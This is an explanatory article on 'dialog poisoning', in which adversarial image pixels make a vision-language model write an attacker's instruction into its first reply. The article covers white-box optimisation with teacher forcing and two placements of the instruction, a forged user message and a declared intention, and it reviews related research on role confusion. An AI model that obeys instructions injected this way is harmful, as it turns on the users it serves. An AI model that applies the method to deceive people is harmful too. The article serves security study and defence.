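# How adversarial images poison a chatbot's conversation through its own replies

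## How a chatbot keeps images and replies in a conversation

Dialog poisoning is an attack on chatbots that accept images. The attacker alters an image's pixels so that a vision-language model (a language model that takes images and text and answers in text) writes the attacker's instruction into its own reply. Each time the user asks something new, the chatbot feeds the earlier replies back to the model, including the one with the instruction, and the model may follow it. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues first demonstrated and named the attack in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023).

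The altered image usually stays in the conversation along with the reply, and it can keep influencing answers on its own. To understand how dialog poisoning works, we therefore have to separate the effect of the image from the effect of the reply. That requires some knowledge of what a model receives each time the user asks a new question.

### Text and pixels in one sequence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages of text. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation on the vectors.

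A vision encoder, a separate network placed before the language model, converts images into the same format. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a common design in which the encoder cuts the picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and refines the vectors by mixing in information from the other patches. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. In Google's Gemma 3, an image of 896 by 896 pixels yields 4,096 patches, and the encoder averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models use more tokens per image, one for each block of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes up 1,296 tokens, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*.

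The visual tokens are then inserted among the text tokens. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how this works in Google's DiffusionGemma. The software writes a placeholder into the text where the picture belongs, and the image's vectors replace it inside the model, forming a single sequence with the text. Models like the one in the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) take in both kinds of token but produce only text, so an image can pass information on through a reply only as words.

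The model produces a reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the part of the reply that already exists. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, write this as a product of probabilities. For a reply made of the tokens w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, it comes to

p(reply | text, image) = p(w₁ | text, image) × p(w₂ | text, image, w₁) × p(w₃ | text, image, w₁, w₂) × …

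So a model's own words count as input to it from the second token onward. Conversations extend the same arrangement across turns.

### What the model receives at turn 3

The model behind a chatbot keeps no memory between turns. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes each request to its models as independent and stateless, and tells developers to append the model's previous output to the next input. In many products, the serving system does this automatically; *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), a study of a large cloud provider, describes the same procedure there. Some services also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that an app sends only the newest message. This changes little except where the text is stored between turns, and OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

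Bagdasaryan and colleagues put the arrangement into a formula. Let x₁ be the user's first message, y₁ the model's first reply, and so on, and let ‖ mean "followed by". At turn n the conversation history is

h = x₁ ‖ y₁ ‖ … ‖ xₙ₋₁ ‖ yₙ₋₁

and the model computes its next reply yₙ from h ‖ xₙ. If a message contains an image, the visual tokens are part of that x.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a harbour and asks where it is, then asks about hotels nearby, then asks which month is best to visit. The table shows the whole input the chatbot receives when the user asks the third question.

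| Part of the input | What it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, text | The question about the place | The user |
| x₁, image | The visual tokens of the photograph | The image, which the user uploaded but a stranger may have made |
| y₁ | The answer naming the harbour | The model |
| x₂ | The question about hotels | The user |
| y₂ | The answer about hotels | The model |
| x₃ | The question about the month | The user |

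The user wrote three of the six parts, probably the shortest three. *SwiftCache* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90 percent of user prompts in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, are shorter than 132 tokens. A single image in Gemma 3 takes up about twice that many tokens. So most of what a model conditions on in such a chat can be material the user never typed.

### Role markers, attention and the KV cache

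The model's input is one long sequence, so chat software inserts role markers to show where each speaker begins and ends. These special tokens label the text that follows as coming from the system (the operator's standing directions), the user or the assistant (the model). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the result as a single flat token sequence. A marker at the very end opens the assistant's turn and cues the model to answer. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns developers. The markers are tokens like any others, and the model learned in training how to interpret them. They don't prove who wrote the text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* allows developers to fill earlier assistant turns with text that Claude never wrote, and the assistant marker looks the same either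 way. The marker also doesn't show why the model wrote a reply, so a reply caused by a doctored picture is marked the same way as an honest answer to a question.

Attention is the operation that lets one position in the sequence draw on others. For every token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights. The output at position t is then the weighted sum

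oₜ = αₜ₁v₁ + αₜ₂v₂ + … + αₜₜvₜ

in which vⱼ is the value of token j and αₜⱼ is the weight it receives, in the notation of *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026). In a vision-language model that puts everything in one sequence, the sum runs over visual tokens and text tokens alike. A word in the fifth reply can draw on a patch of the photograph from turn 1 as directly as on a sentence from turn 4. Being available is one thing and carrying weight is another, of course, and whether the weights on an old image fade as text piles up behind it is a matter for measurement.

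The sum above needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These do not change when a new token is added at the end, so the system stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. It can also keep them between turns, because each turn's input begins with the whole of the previous one. On ShareGPT conversations averaging 6,231 input tokens, Hu and colleagues measured 0.11 seconds to the first word of a reply with this reuse and 0.72 seconds without it. The cache speeds up replies but removes nothing from the input. In all but the lowest layer of the network, a token's key and value contain information from the tokens before it, so the stored entries for a reply carry traces of the image that preceded it. An experimenter who removes the image therefore has to recompute everything after it. Ordinary systems do this anyway, since they reuse stored entries only for the part of the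 input before the first change.

### What products drop

The formula for h describes a chatbot that keeps everything, and many do, at least for a while. In the standard behaviour that Anthropic's *Context windows* sets out, earlier turns stay in full, images included, until the conversation nears the model's limit, which for current Claude models is mostly a million tokens. Beyond that, practice varies:

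- Some chat apps discard the oldest material first. Google's *Manage application history* suggests a sliding window to developers, in which the model gets only the last N turns.
- Others replace old turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that does so at 150,000 tokens by default and then drops every message before the summary. In the version in OpenAI's *Compaction*, the replacement is an encrypted item that people cannot read, and some of the earlier messages may survive beside it.
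- Software that operates a computer through screenshots often drops pictures and keeps the words. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends keeping the latest few screenshots and putting a short note in place of the older ones.

Keeping old images can also improve performance. *When History Is Multimodal* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening the history of an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. On one image-search benchmark, the agent succeeded on 31.7 percent of tasks when old images stayed in the history as images, 24.0 percent when a text summary replaced the old material, and 27.3 percent with the full history. The paper's method also stores old text as images and shrinks the older pages, so the model receives neither the images nor the replies in their original form.

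In an ordinary chat about one photograph, the picture from turn 1 and the reply to it are both still in the context at turn 5, unless the app uses a very short window. Even the largest image takes up only 4,784 tokens in a Claude model, and five questions with their answers add a few thousand more.

### Adversarial images and a user who is the victim

An adversarial image is one whose pixels someone has altered by optimisation to make a model respond as an attacker wants. The alteration is called the perturbation, usually written δ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the classic definition for a classifier θ, a program that sorts pictures into categories: θ(x) = y for the ordinary image x, but θ(x + δ) = y\* for the altered one, where y\* is the attacker's choice. With a vision-language model, the target is a piece of text instead of a category. The encoder turns pixels into vectors by smooth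 arithmetic, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the probability of the target text, and can keep adjusting the pixels until the model produces it. Schlarmann and Hein let each colour value move by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3 percent, which people rarely notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no such limit, and some of their perturbations look like a processing fault in one part of the picture.

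Such an image can serve two different attacks. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and uploads a doctored picture to get an answer that the model's safeguards would otherwise refuse. Dialog poisoning is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which content from a third party carries instructions to the model and the user is the victim. The idea comes from attacks that use text. For example, a web page can contain an instruction to any language model that summarises it, and the model may obey. Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that images make such attacks possible even against a chatbot with no internet access, because users themselves bring in pictures from outside. They mention marketing emails and the photo on a job applicant's CV as possible carriers.

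A jailbreaker sees every answer and can try again, but in an indirect injection the user is an innocent victim and the attacker only supplies the image. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker neither sees nor controls the conversation before or after the upload, and has to guess what the user will ask. The chatbot also has to keep talking sensibly about the picture, or the user will grow suspicious and leave. Because the attacker can insert content only once, any influence on turn 5 has to come from something that entered the history at turn 1 or from later text that it produced.

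### Two routes from turn 1 to turn 5

At the fifth question the model works from

x₁ ‖ y₁ ‖ x₂ ‖ y₂ ‖ x₃ ‖ y₃ ‖ x₄ ‖ y₄ ‖ x₅

with the adversarial image inside x₁. The image can affect the answer y₅ in two ways. Along the image route, the model attends to the visual tokens in x₁ while it composes y₅, and the perturbation acts on the answer much as it did at turn 1. Schlarmann and Hein built their attack on this possibility and call the image a "visual memory". Along the reply route, the image has already done its work by changing y₁, and the model now takes its lead from the text of that reply, or of later replies that y₁ has changed in turn.

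Dialog poisoning is designed to use the reply route by getting an instruction into y₁, which then becomes the poisoned reply. But the image stays in the conversation after that reply, so if y₅ obeys the attacker, either route or both could be responsible. Separating their effects requires removing the image and keeping the replies, or keeping the image and replacing the poisoned replies with clean ones. The screenshot-pruning software above routinely removes images but would leave a poisoned reply untouched.

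Steering is persistent if it continues over several turns, whatever the cause, and self-reinforcing if later replies add to it. A single poisoned reply, y₁, could make steering persistent by staying in the history, where the model processes it again each turn, even if y₂, y₃ and y₄ add nothing. Deleting y₁ and the image should then stop the effect. Later replies could reinforce the steering if each one restates the instruction, or if four answers in the same odd style make a fifth more likely. The effect could then outlast y₁, and a sliding window that discards the oldest turn would remove y₁ too late to stop it.

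Bagdasaryan and colleagues' explanation of their attack supports only the claim that the poisoned first reply influences the model for as long as it remains in the conversation history. Their name for the attack, "self-injecting", sounds like a stronger claim.

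## The 2023 experiment that put an instruction into a chatbot's first reply

Bagdasaryan and three colleagues at Cornell Tech ran their experiment in 2023, when ChatGPT and Google's Bard were only beginning to accept pictures. They demonstrated two attacks, using both images and sounds. In one, a targeted-output attack, the model answers the user's first question with text chosen by the attacker, and the attack ends there. In an example retold in Dark Reading's *LLMs Open to Manipulation Using Doctored Images, Audio* (2023), the user asks about a recording of birdsong, and the chatbot recommends a malicious website for more information on the "very rare bird".

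Dialog poisoning starts the same way, except that the chosen text is an instruction. The image makes the model write this instruction in its first reply, and the model then follows it in later replies. The paper explains both steps but gives much less evidence for the second.

### What the attacker knows and controls

The user in this scenario means no harm, and nobody has tampered with the chatbot. The attacker only prepares the image or sound file, but has a full copy of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Security researchers call this white-box access. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered it realistic because developers publish the weights of many strong models and closed models can leak.

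The assumption is still demanding, because each perturbation works against one particular model and the attacker has to know which one the victim will use. *Indirect Prompt Injection Into LLMs Using Images and Sounds* (Nassi, 2023), a talk one of the four gave at the Black Hat Europe security conference, lists this among the attack's limitations, along with the possibility that compression may spoil the perturbation. Many websites compress uploaded pictures, so an image could lose its effect before any victim downloads it. The talk mentions ChatGPT and Bard only as possible targets for a later version of the attack.

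The attacker can't see the chat, which matters most at the first question, because the first reply depends on the question as well as the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest optimising for a set of plausible questions and hoping the user asks something similar. In their experiments, the user always began by asking for a description of the image or sound. They report no tests with other openings, so we don't know how often the poisoned reply would appear if the user asked, for example, who took the photograph.

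### Two approaches that failed

The simplest way to put an instruction into a picture is to write it there. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this, and neither of their two models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, followed the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found a likely reason in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. LLaVA and two similar models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, could not recognise even black words on a white background. This was a limitation of the models of that period, and models that read text in images well, such as GPT-4V and Gemini, are more prone to obey it. Written text has a further drawback for an attacker because the user can read it too.

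They also considered altering the image's pixels so that the vision encoder would turn the image into the vectors for the words of an instruction. If this worked, the model would in effect receive the instruction as text.

Trying to make an image's vectors match those of a written instruction runs into what researchers call the modality gap. The vectors for images and words come from two different networks that weren't trained to produce similar results, and no image's vectors come close enough to the text's. An instruction also may not fit, because it takes several tokens, and ImageBind, the encoder in PandaGPT, condenses a whole image into one vector of the size that the language model uses for a single token. Even if the match were perfect, the vectors would no longer describe the image, so the model couldn't answer the user's questions about it.

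### Working backwards from the reply

The approach that worked leaves open how the model represents the image and specifies only what it should write. The attacker picks a target text y\* and searches for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise over δ: L( θ(question, image + δ), y\* )

Here θ is the model and L is the loss, a number that measures how far the model is from producing y\*. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use the cross-entropy. For a target of m tokens, it is

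L = −log p(y\*₁) − log p(y\*₂ | y\*₁) − … − log p(y\*ₘ | y\*₁, …, y\*ₘ₋₁)

where every probability also depends on the question and the altered image. This sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole target, so pushing it down makes the target more likely.

The attack is reliable only when the loss is very small, because the probabilities of the target tokens multiply. If the model gives each of 20 target tokens a probability of 0.9, it produces the complete string about 12 percent of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 82 percent of the time.

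To lower the loss, the attacker adjusts the pixels in many small steps, as in attacks on image classifiers. This is harder to start with a chatbot, because it writes a sentence instead of giving a single answer. Before the optimisation has had any effect, the model responds to a request for a description with an ordinary description. Its second word then follows an ordinary first word, so the attacker can't tell from its probabilities how likely the target's second word would be after the target's first.

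Teacher forcing solves this. To compute the loss for the fifth token, the attacker's software puts the four correct target tokens before it, regardless of what the model would have written. Every position in the target then gives a usable measurement from the first round, and the attacker can add up each pixel's effect on all of them. The name comes from language model training, where the correct text also replaces the model's own attempts.

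In the real attack, the model continues from its own tokens instead of being given the target tokens. If it departs from the target early, the later tokens lose the context the attacker optimised them for, so the first few words of the poisoned reply are especially important.

The loss covers only the first reply, so the optimisation doesn't directly reward an image that steers later answers. Any effect at turn 2 has to come from the text of the first reply, which is what Bagdasaryan and colleagues rely on, or as a side effect of the image.

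### The instruction's way back into the input

In dialog poisoning the target text is an instruction, w. One of the paper's examples is an instruction to talk like a pirate. Let x₁ stand for the user's first question together with the altered image. The first three turns are then

y₁ = θ(x₁) = w

y₂ = θ(x₁ ‖ w ‖ x₂)

y₃ = θ(x₁ ‖ w ‖ x₂ ‖ y₂ ‖ x₃)

At turn 1, the user asks for a description and receives a reply that contains the instruction w. At turn 2, the user asks something else, such as what season the picture shows. The chat history puts w into the model's input without the attacker needing access to the chat software, and the model answers in pirate speech. At turn 3, the input contains both w and y₂, an example of the model talking like a pirate.

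Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the attack self-injecting because the model's output, which contains the instruction, becomes part of its own input. In their explanation, the instruction alone causes the later pirate speech, and the image has to work only once. But x₁, which contains the image, appears on every line above, and y₂ appears on the third. The pirate speech in the third reply could therefore come from the image, the instruction or the earlier pirate reply.

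Nassi's talk describes a chatbot that uses a sliding window, taking only its last k replies into account. If k is 3, the model receives the instruction in its first reply at turns 2, 3 and 4. By turn 5 that reply has dropped out, and the history could hold three replies in pirate speech. A conversation of that length could have shown whether the steering was self-reinforcing, but the paper reports none that continued after the first reply had dropped out.

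### A forged user message or a declared intention

The equation y₁ = w is a simplification, because the reply needs some text around the instruction. The paper describes two ways to place the instruction in the reply and calls both effective, but gives no figures for either.

In one version, the model's first reply contains a forged message from the user. The model writes a bland answer to the first question, then the role marker that opens a user's turn, and then the instruction. Because the model's input is one flat sequence, at the next turn it appears to contain a complete exchange in which the user asked for pirate speech. The attack depends on the marker, which an operator can filter out as the model writes because no legitimate reply would contain one. Without the marker, the instruction is read as part of the assistant's turn.

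In the other version, the model writes in its answer that it will follow the instruction from now on. This needs no special marker, because a statement of intent is ordinary in an assistant's turn. A filter would have to recognise the sentence's meaning, which is much harder than matching a token. Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose this version for that reason.

The forged user message exploits the model's training to do what users ask, while the declared intention works only if the model acts on a commitment it made in an earlier reply.

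### Pirates, Harry Potter, a cow and Italy

The experiments ran LLaVA-7B and PandaGPT-7B, two openly available models with about 7 billion weights each, on a single graphics card. LLaVA accepts images and text, while PandaGPT handles six kinds of input, including sound. Their encoders differ (CLIP in LLaVA, ImageBind in PandaGPT), but both use Vicuna, a chatbot derived from Meta's LLaMA, as their language model. An instruction in the conversation history is text, which the language model processes, so for the second step of the attack the experiment comes closer to testing one model than two.

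The experiment used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, at 1 it samples from its unadjusted probabilities, and values in between favour the likelier tokens more than 1 does. The same image and questions can therefore lead to different conversations, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues warn that others may not be able to reproduce their examples fully.

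Four of the dialogs they print involve harmless instructions:

- LLaVA talks like a pirate when the user asks about one altered image.
- With another image, it talks like Harry Potter.
- With a third, it mentions a cow in its answers while still analysing what the picture shows.
- PandaGPT, which received an altered audio clip, brings up Italy.

Another dialog with LLaVA uses a harmful instruction hidden in a picture of a crying boy. Strange instructions work well in these demonstrations because a chatbot rarely starts talking like a pirate by chance. A single dialog is therefore enough to show that something unusual has happened, but not how often it happens.

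The cow dialog supports the threat model's assumption that the user can keep discussing the picture. Ordinary adversarial images make a model misdescribe them, but here the model answers the question and follows the instruction in the same reply.

The paper presents the Italy dialog and the harmful one each next to a dialog about the same file without the perturbation. These comparisons are the closest thing to a control in the paper. They indicate that the altered file caused the odd behaviour, but they can't show whether it did so directly or through the poisoned reply, because the conversation with the original file contains neither an adversarial input nor a poisoned reply.

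### Does the first reply do the steering?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues claim that the poisoned reply will influence the model's answers for as long as it stays in the conversation history. They add that the attack's success depends on how well the model follows instructions and keeps track of the conversation. The printed dialogs are consistent with these claims, but there are only a handful of them, and the group describes them as initial proofs of concept.

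The paper gives no success rates, so the attack might work nine times out of ten or one time out of ten. The phrase "as long as" makes a claim about duration, but the paper doesn't report how many turns the steering lasts, so readers can't tell whether the effect weakens as the conversation grows.

The most serious gap is that no run tests the reply without the image, or the image without the reply. The attacker optimised the image until the model announced that it would talk like a pirate. The visual tokens that produced this announcement are still in the context at turn 2, and they might also push later answers toward pirate speech. Perhaps the model would have talked like a pirate even if someone had replaced its first reply with a plain description of the scene.

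Zhang and colleagues developed a different attack, in which the image steers the answers directly. They contrast it with the 2023 attack, in which they say the model follows the instruction "if and only if" it receives its own output again as context for later replies. Their claim means that rereading the instruction is enough to make the model follow it, and that the image would not produce the behaviour without the reply.

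The 2025 paper cites no experiment for either half of the statement. Shmatikov and Bagdasaryan (spelled Bagdasarian in the 2025 paper) worked on both papers, so the statement comes partly from people who know the attack at first hand and may well have seen it fail when the history was missing. For the same reason, it can't count as independent confirmation. It is also only one sentence in a review of related work, where it follows a remark that the 2023 examples came "without systematic evaluation".

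Models like LLaVA often ignored instructions in plain text. Zhang and colleagues measured this as a baseline for their attack, giving LLaVA an unaltered image, a question about it and an explicit written instruction. When LLaVA was told to use a positive tone, 68 percent of its answers were positive, compared with 13 percent without any instruction. It answered in Spanish only 1 percent of the time when told to, and in French 8 percent. Whether a poisoned reply works must therefore depend a great deal on which instruction it contains.

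One of their remarks raises a problem for the 2023 explanation. They state that LLaVA does not follow a written instruction to talk like Harry Potter, yet one of the original demonstrations of dialog poisoning was a Harry Potter dialog with LLaVA. If the model ignores that instruction in writing, then perhaps the written instruction did not change its style in 2023, and the image is the obvious alternative.

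This is only a hint, for three reasons. The 2025 paper used a larger version of LLaVA, with 13 billion weights and Llama 2 in place of Vicuna. Its instruction came from the user, whereas in the 2023 attack the model declares that it will comply, and a declaration may work better than a request. Zhang and colleagues' example dialog also comes from MiniGPT-4, not LLaVA. Even so, the remark is hard to reconcile with their own "only if".

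The attack by Zhang and colleagues shows that a perturbation can steer a model's answers without any instruction in the replies. They optimised their images to do this and the 2023 group did not, so the older images may have had no such effect, but we can no longer safely assume that. The poisoned reply probably did contribute in 2023, since these models followed at least some written instructions, but nobody has measured how much it contributed to the 2023 attack.

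### An instruction that the user can read

For the reply to carry the instruction, the model has to write it out where the user can see it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concede that neither placement is stealthy for this reason. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection and present their own method as a remedy because it doesn't force fixed text into the reply.

In the 2023 paper, the researchers suggest that an attacker could paraphrase the instruction so that it attracts less attention. They did not test this, and they note that the model must still be able to follow the paraphrase. Innocuous wording is harder for the user to spot, but also harder for the model to follow. LLaVA and PandaGPT were small models with a limited ability to follow instructions, so they may have needed plain ones. A more capable model could probably act on a subtler hint, so paraphrasing may be a better option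 for attackers now than it was then. However, as long as the attack works through the model's replies, something in the visible text has to influence the model, and an attentive user has a chance to notice it.

The user can read the instruction once the chatbot has given its first reply. Bagdasaryan told Dark Reading that the user "has no idea" that the image or the audio contains anything bad, which is compatible with the paper if it refers to the moment before the upload, when the instruction exists only as altered pixels. Even then the changes were not well hidden, since the group did not limit how much the pixels could change, and Nassi acknowledged in the talk that people might be able to see the changes. The talk covered two kinds of image, one with changes all over and a "sticker" version that alters only a few rows of pixels.

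The protection that the visible text offers depends on the instruction and the setting. Someone who asks about a photograph and gets an announcement about pirates will probably conclude that the chatbot is malfunctioning and open a new chat, which ends the attack. An instruction to speak well of a certain company would be harder to notice. If a program sends pictures to the model and shows the user only the final result, perhaps nobody will read the first reply.

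### A single-turn attack?

Schlarmann and Hein place the 2023 paper among single-turn attacks, in which the context is one user prompt and the influence on later prompts isn't considered. This description fits the targeted-output attack, which ends after one reply, and the optimisation behind dialog poisoning, since the loss is computed only up to the end of y₁. Schlarmann and Hein include a later turn in their own objective and test conversations of up to 27 turns.

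Dialog poisoning is meant to change the replies after the first, so it would be more accurate to call it a single-turn optimisation with a multi-turn effect than a single-turn attack. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), an early survey, describes the attack as imposing a pattern of behaviour throughout a conversation. Dark Reading likewise reported that the Harry Potter style continues after the user has stopped asking about the image. The experiment demonstrated this multi-turn effect but did not measure it.

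Schlarmann and Hein's practical criticism of single-turn attacks holds up better than the label. They argue that these attacks either produce the attacker's text in response to unrelated questions, which makes users suspicious, or work only if the user asks a specific question right after uploading the image. Dialog poisoning has both problems. The instruction must appear in the first reply, so a user who begins with an unexpected question may never trigger it. If it does appear, it is out of place in an answer about a photograph, and an instruction such as the one about pirates then affects every later answer.

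A brief search for papers from June 2025 onward found no replication of dialog poisoning on newer models. Schlarmann and Hein tested newer models, including Qwen3-VL, but their attack works through an image that stays in the context, so their results don't show whether a poisoned reply would still work.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected more complex models to be vulnerable to more sophisticated instructions. They thought the attack was limited by the models' ability to follow instructions, not by the injection method. This prediction is reasonable if a better model also acts on its own earlier statements. But models that follow instructions better might also be better at judging whose instructions to follow, which could make them harder to poison.

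## Why a model follows instructions that appear in its own replies

If a poisoned reply announces that the model will talk like a pirate, the model may go on to do so, even though no user asked for it. There are at least three possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

A model may follow an instruction in its own reply because it misreads the role and processes the instruction as if the user had given it. The model could also treat the instruction as its own stated plan and still act on it, because it learned to predict text, and in most text a speaker who announces a plan goes on to carry it out. Or it may imitate the style of an earlier reply. After one reply in pirate speech, another is the most likely continuation, whether or not the instruction is still there.

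The steering could persist because the model misreads the instruction's role or keeps to a commitment it made, and it could reinforce itself if the model imitates its earlier replies. But imitation doesn't easily explain how the steering begins, because the history at turn 2 contains no pirate speech unless the model made its announcement in that style.

### Measuring which speaker a model takes a passage to have

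Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a way to measure how a model represents the speaker of a passage. At each layer of the network, a model holds a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property off these vectors, in this case the role. For a token with hidden state h, the probe computes

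P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

where wᵣ and bᵣ are the weights the probe has learned for role r. The sum runs over the possible roles s: system, user, assistant, tool (the output of programs such as a web browser) and the model's private reasoning. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's "Userness" and that of the assistant role its "Assistantness".

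Ordinary chats would make poor training data for such a probe. User messages carry user markers and also tend to be questions, so the probe could score well just by recognising questions. Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of web text that were not from conversations and wrapped each one in every role's markers in turn. The words were identical in all versions, so the probe could learn only how the markers affect the hidden states. The researchers excluded the marker tokens and added random filler text so that the probe could not infer a passage's role from its position.

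They then applied the probes to real dialogue, which the training data had not included. In a short chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the assistant's replies had an average Assistantness of 96 percent. The average was 92 percent both when the researchers deleted every role marker and when they wrapped the whole chat in user markers. In the second case, the replies' Userness was only 1 percent. Although the probe had been trained only on the effect of markers, it was responding to how the text was written.

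The same happened in four open models across 200 conversations in which each model wrote its own replies. The table gives the range across the models when the text had its correct markers and when the researchers marked it as tool output.

| Text | Probability of its original role, correct markers | Probability of its original role, tool markers | Probability of the tool role, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
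| Written by users | 84–100% | 76–88% | 9–20% |
| Written by the assistant | 93–100% | 85–98% | 2–12% |

The markers had some effect, since every model's probabilities are lower in the second column than in the first. But when the markers and the style conflicted, the style had a much larger effect.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether the probe's readings predict behaviour. In 1,000 trials, gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained the same command each time, and only the text around it varied. The model carried out the command in 2 percent of the trials where the command's Userness was lowest and in 70 percent of those where it was highest. The surrounding text may have affected compliance in other ways, but compliance also rose with Userness among versions that all presented the command as the user's.

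Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, used a different method to find a user direction in hidden states. They compared how a model represents the user's and the assistant's perspective on the same dialogue. Pushing the hidden states along that direction made the output more like a user's, which suggests that a model uses its representation of roles when it writes.

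### Two placements, two different problems

One of the two ways to place an instruction in the poisoned reply is to forge a user message, in which both the role marker and the style indicate a user. If an operator filters out the marker, the middle of the assistant's turn still contains a short request written the way users write. If style outweighs markers there as it does in tool output, the model would still process the request largely as the user's, and the filter would protect less than one might expect.

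That is an extrapolation, because Ye and colleagues moved user-style text into tool output, not into the assistant's turn. In the image attack, a bland answer in the assistant's style comes before the forged request, which might make the model less likely to read the request as the user's. The models Ye and colleagues studied, with 20 to 120 billion weights, are also much newer than LLaVA and PandaGPT.

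The declared intention is in the assistant's voice and appears in the assistant's turn, so the probes should give it a high Assistantness, which would be correct. A model that identified roles perfectly could ignore the forged request and still act on the declaration, because the declaration really is its own output. So a misread role can't easily explain the version that Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose for their demonstrations. To explain it, we need to know how models use replies that they correctly treat as their own.

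### Early answers that stick

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that models keep relying on what they have already written. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, they split 600 task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one word problem, the user first asks only how long it will take a boy to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

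In tests of 15 models on six kinds of task, performance was 39 percent lower on average when the model received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. When a single message contained all the pieces, performance was 95 percent of the original level, so rewording the instruction as pieces did not cause the drop. Splitting the instruction across messages also made the models much less reliable, with an average gap of about 50 points on a 100-point scale between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

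Laban and colleagues found that the models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those first answers. Relying on an earlier answer resembles keeping a commitment, although a premature answer to a word problem is not a promise about future behaviour. The comparison also can't show that the replies caused the problem, because the user's information arrived differently too. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a gap between what the user means and what the model understands.

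Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations of the same kind, kept the user's messages, and replaced all of the model's replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. The shorter history did not explain the change, because in a smaller sample, filler text as long as the original replies raised the score by 0.068, about as much as the single word did (0.069).

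The average gain of 0.027 is small compared with the total loss from spreading an instruction over several turns, which ranged from 0.137 to 0.224 depending on the model. But the effect varied widely by task. Replacing the replies raised the score by 0.223 in tasks that required calls to outside programs. It lowered the score by 0.133 in programming tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful work. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 51 percent of failures into successes and 15 percent of successes into failures.

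For dialog poisoning, the effect of a single early reply matters more than the effect of the whole history. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model regenerate everything after it. In 64 percent of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. It made almost no difference how far the replaced reply was from the final question, so an early reply could matter as much as a recent one.

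The 64 percent figure probably overstates how often one reply decides the outcome. The researchers had selected conversations with poor results, and in the right-or-wrong tasks these could only stay the same or improve. When they reran 60 of the strongest replacements twice, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A cleaner experiment supports imitation, although it concerns arithmetic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running sum and report the result. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

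Some decline would be expected even if the model had a constant probability p of getting each step right. The chance of an unbroken run would fall to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99. But in the experiment, accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong, so old mistakes carried forward don't account for the fall in per-turn accuracy.

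A model's accuracy could fall during a conversation because of the conversation's length or because of mistakes in the model's earlier replies. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the past replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as they inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Since they changed only the content of the replies, the experiment shows that a model's earlier replies can affect its later ones in conversations without images.

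Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, handled long histories better than smaller models did. They were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that both results come from large models' skill at picking up patterns from examples in their input, including patterns of mistakes.

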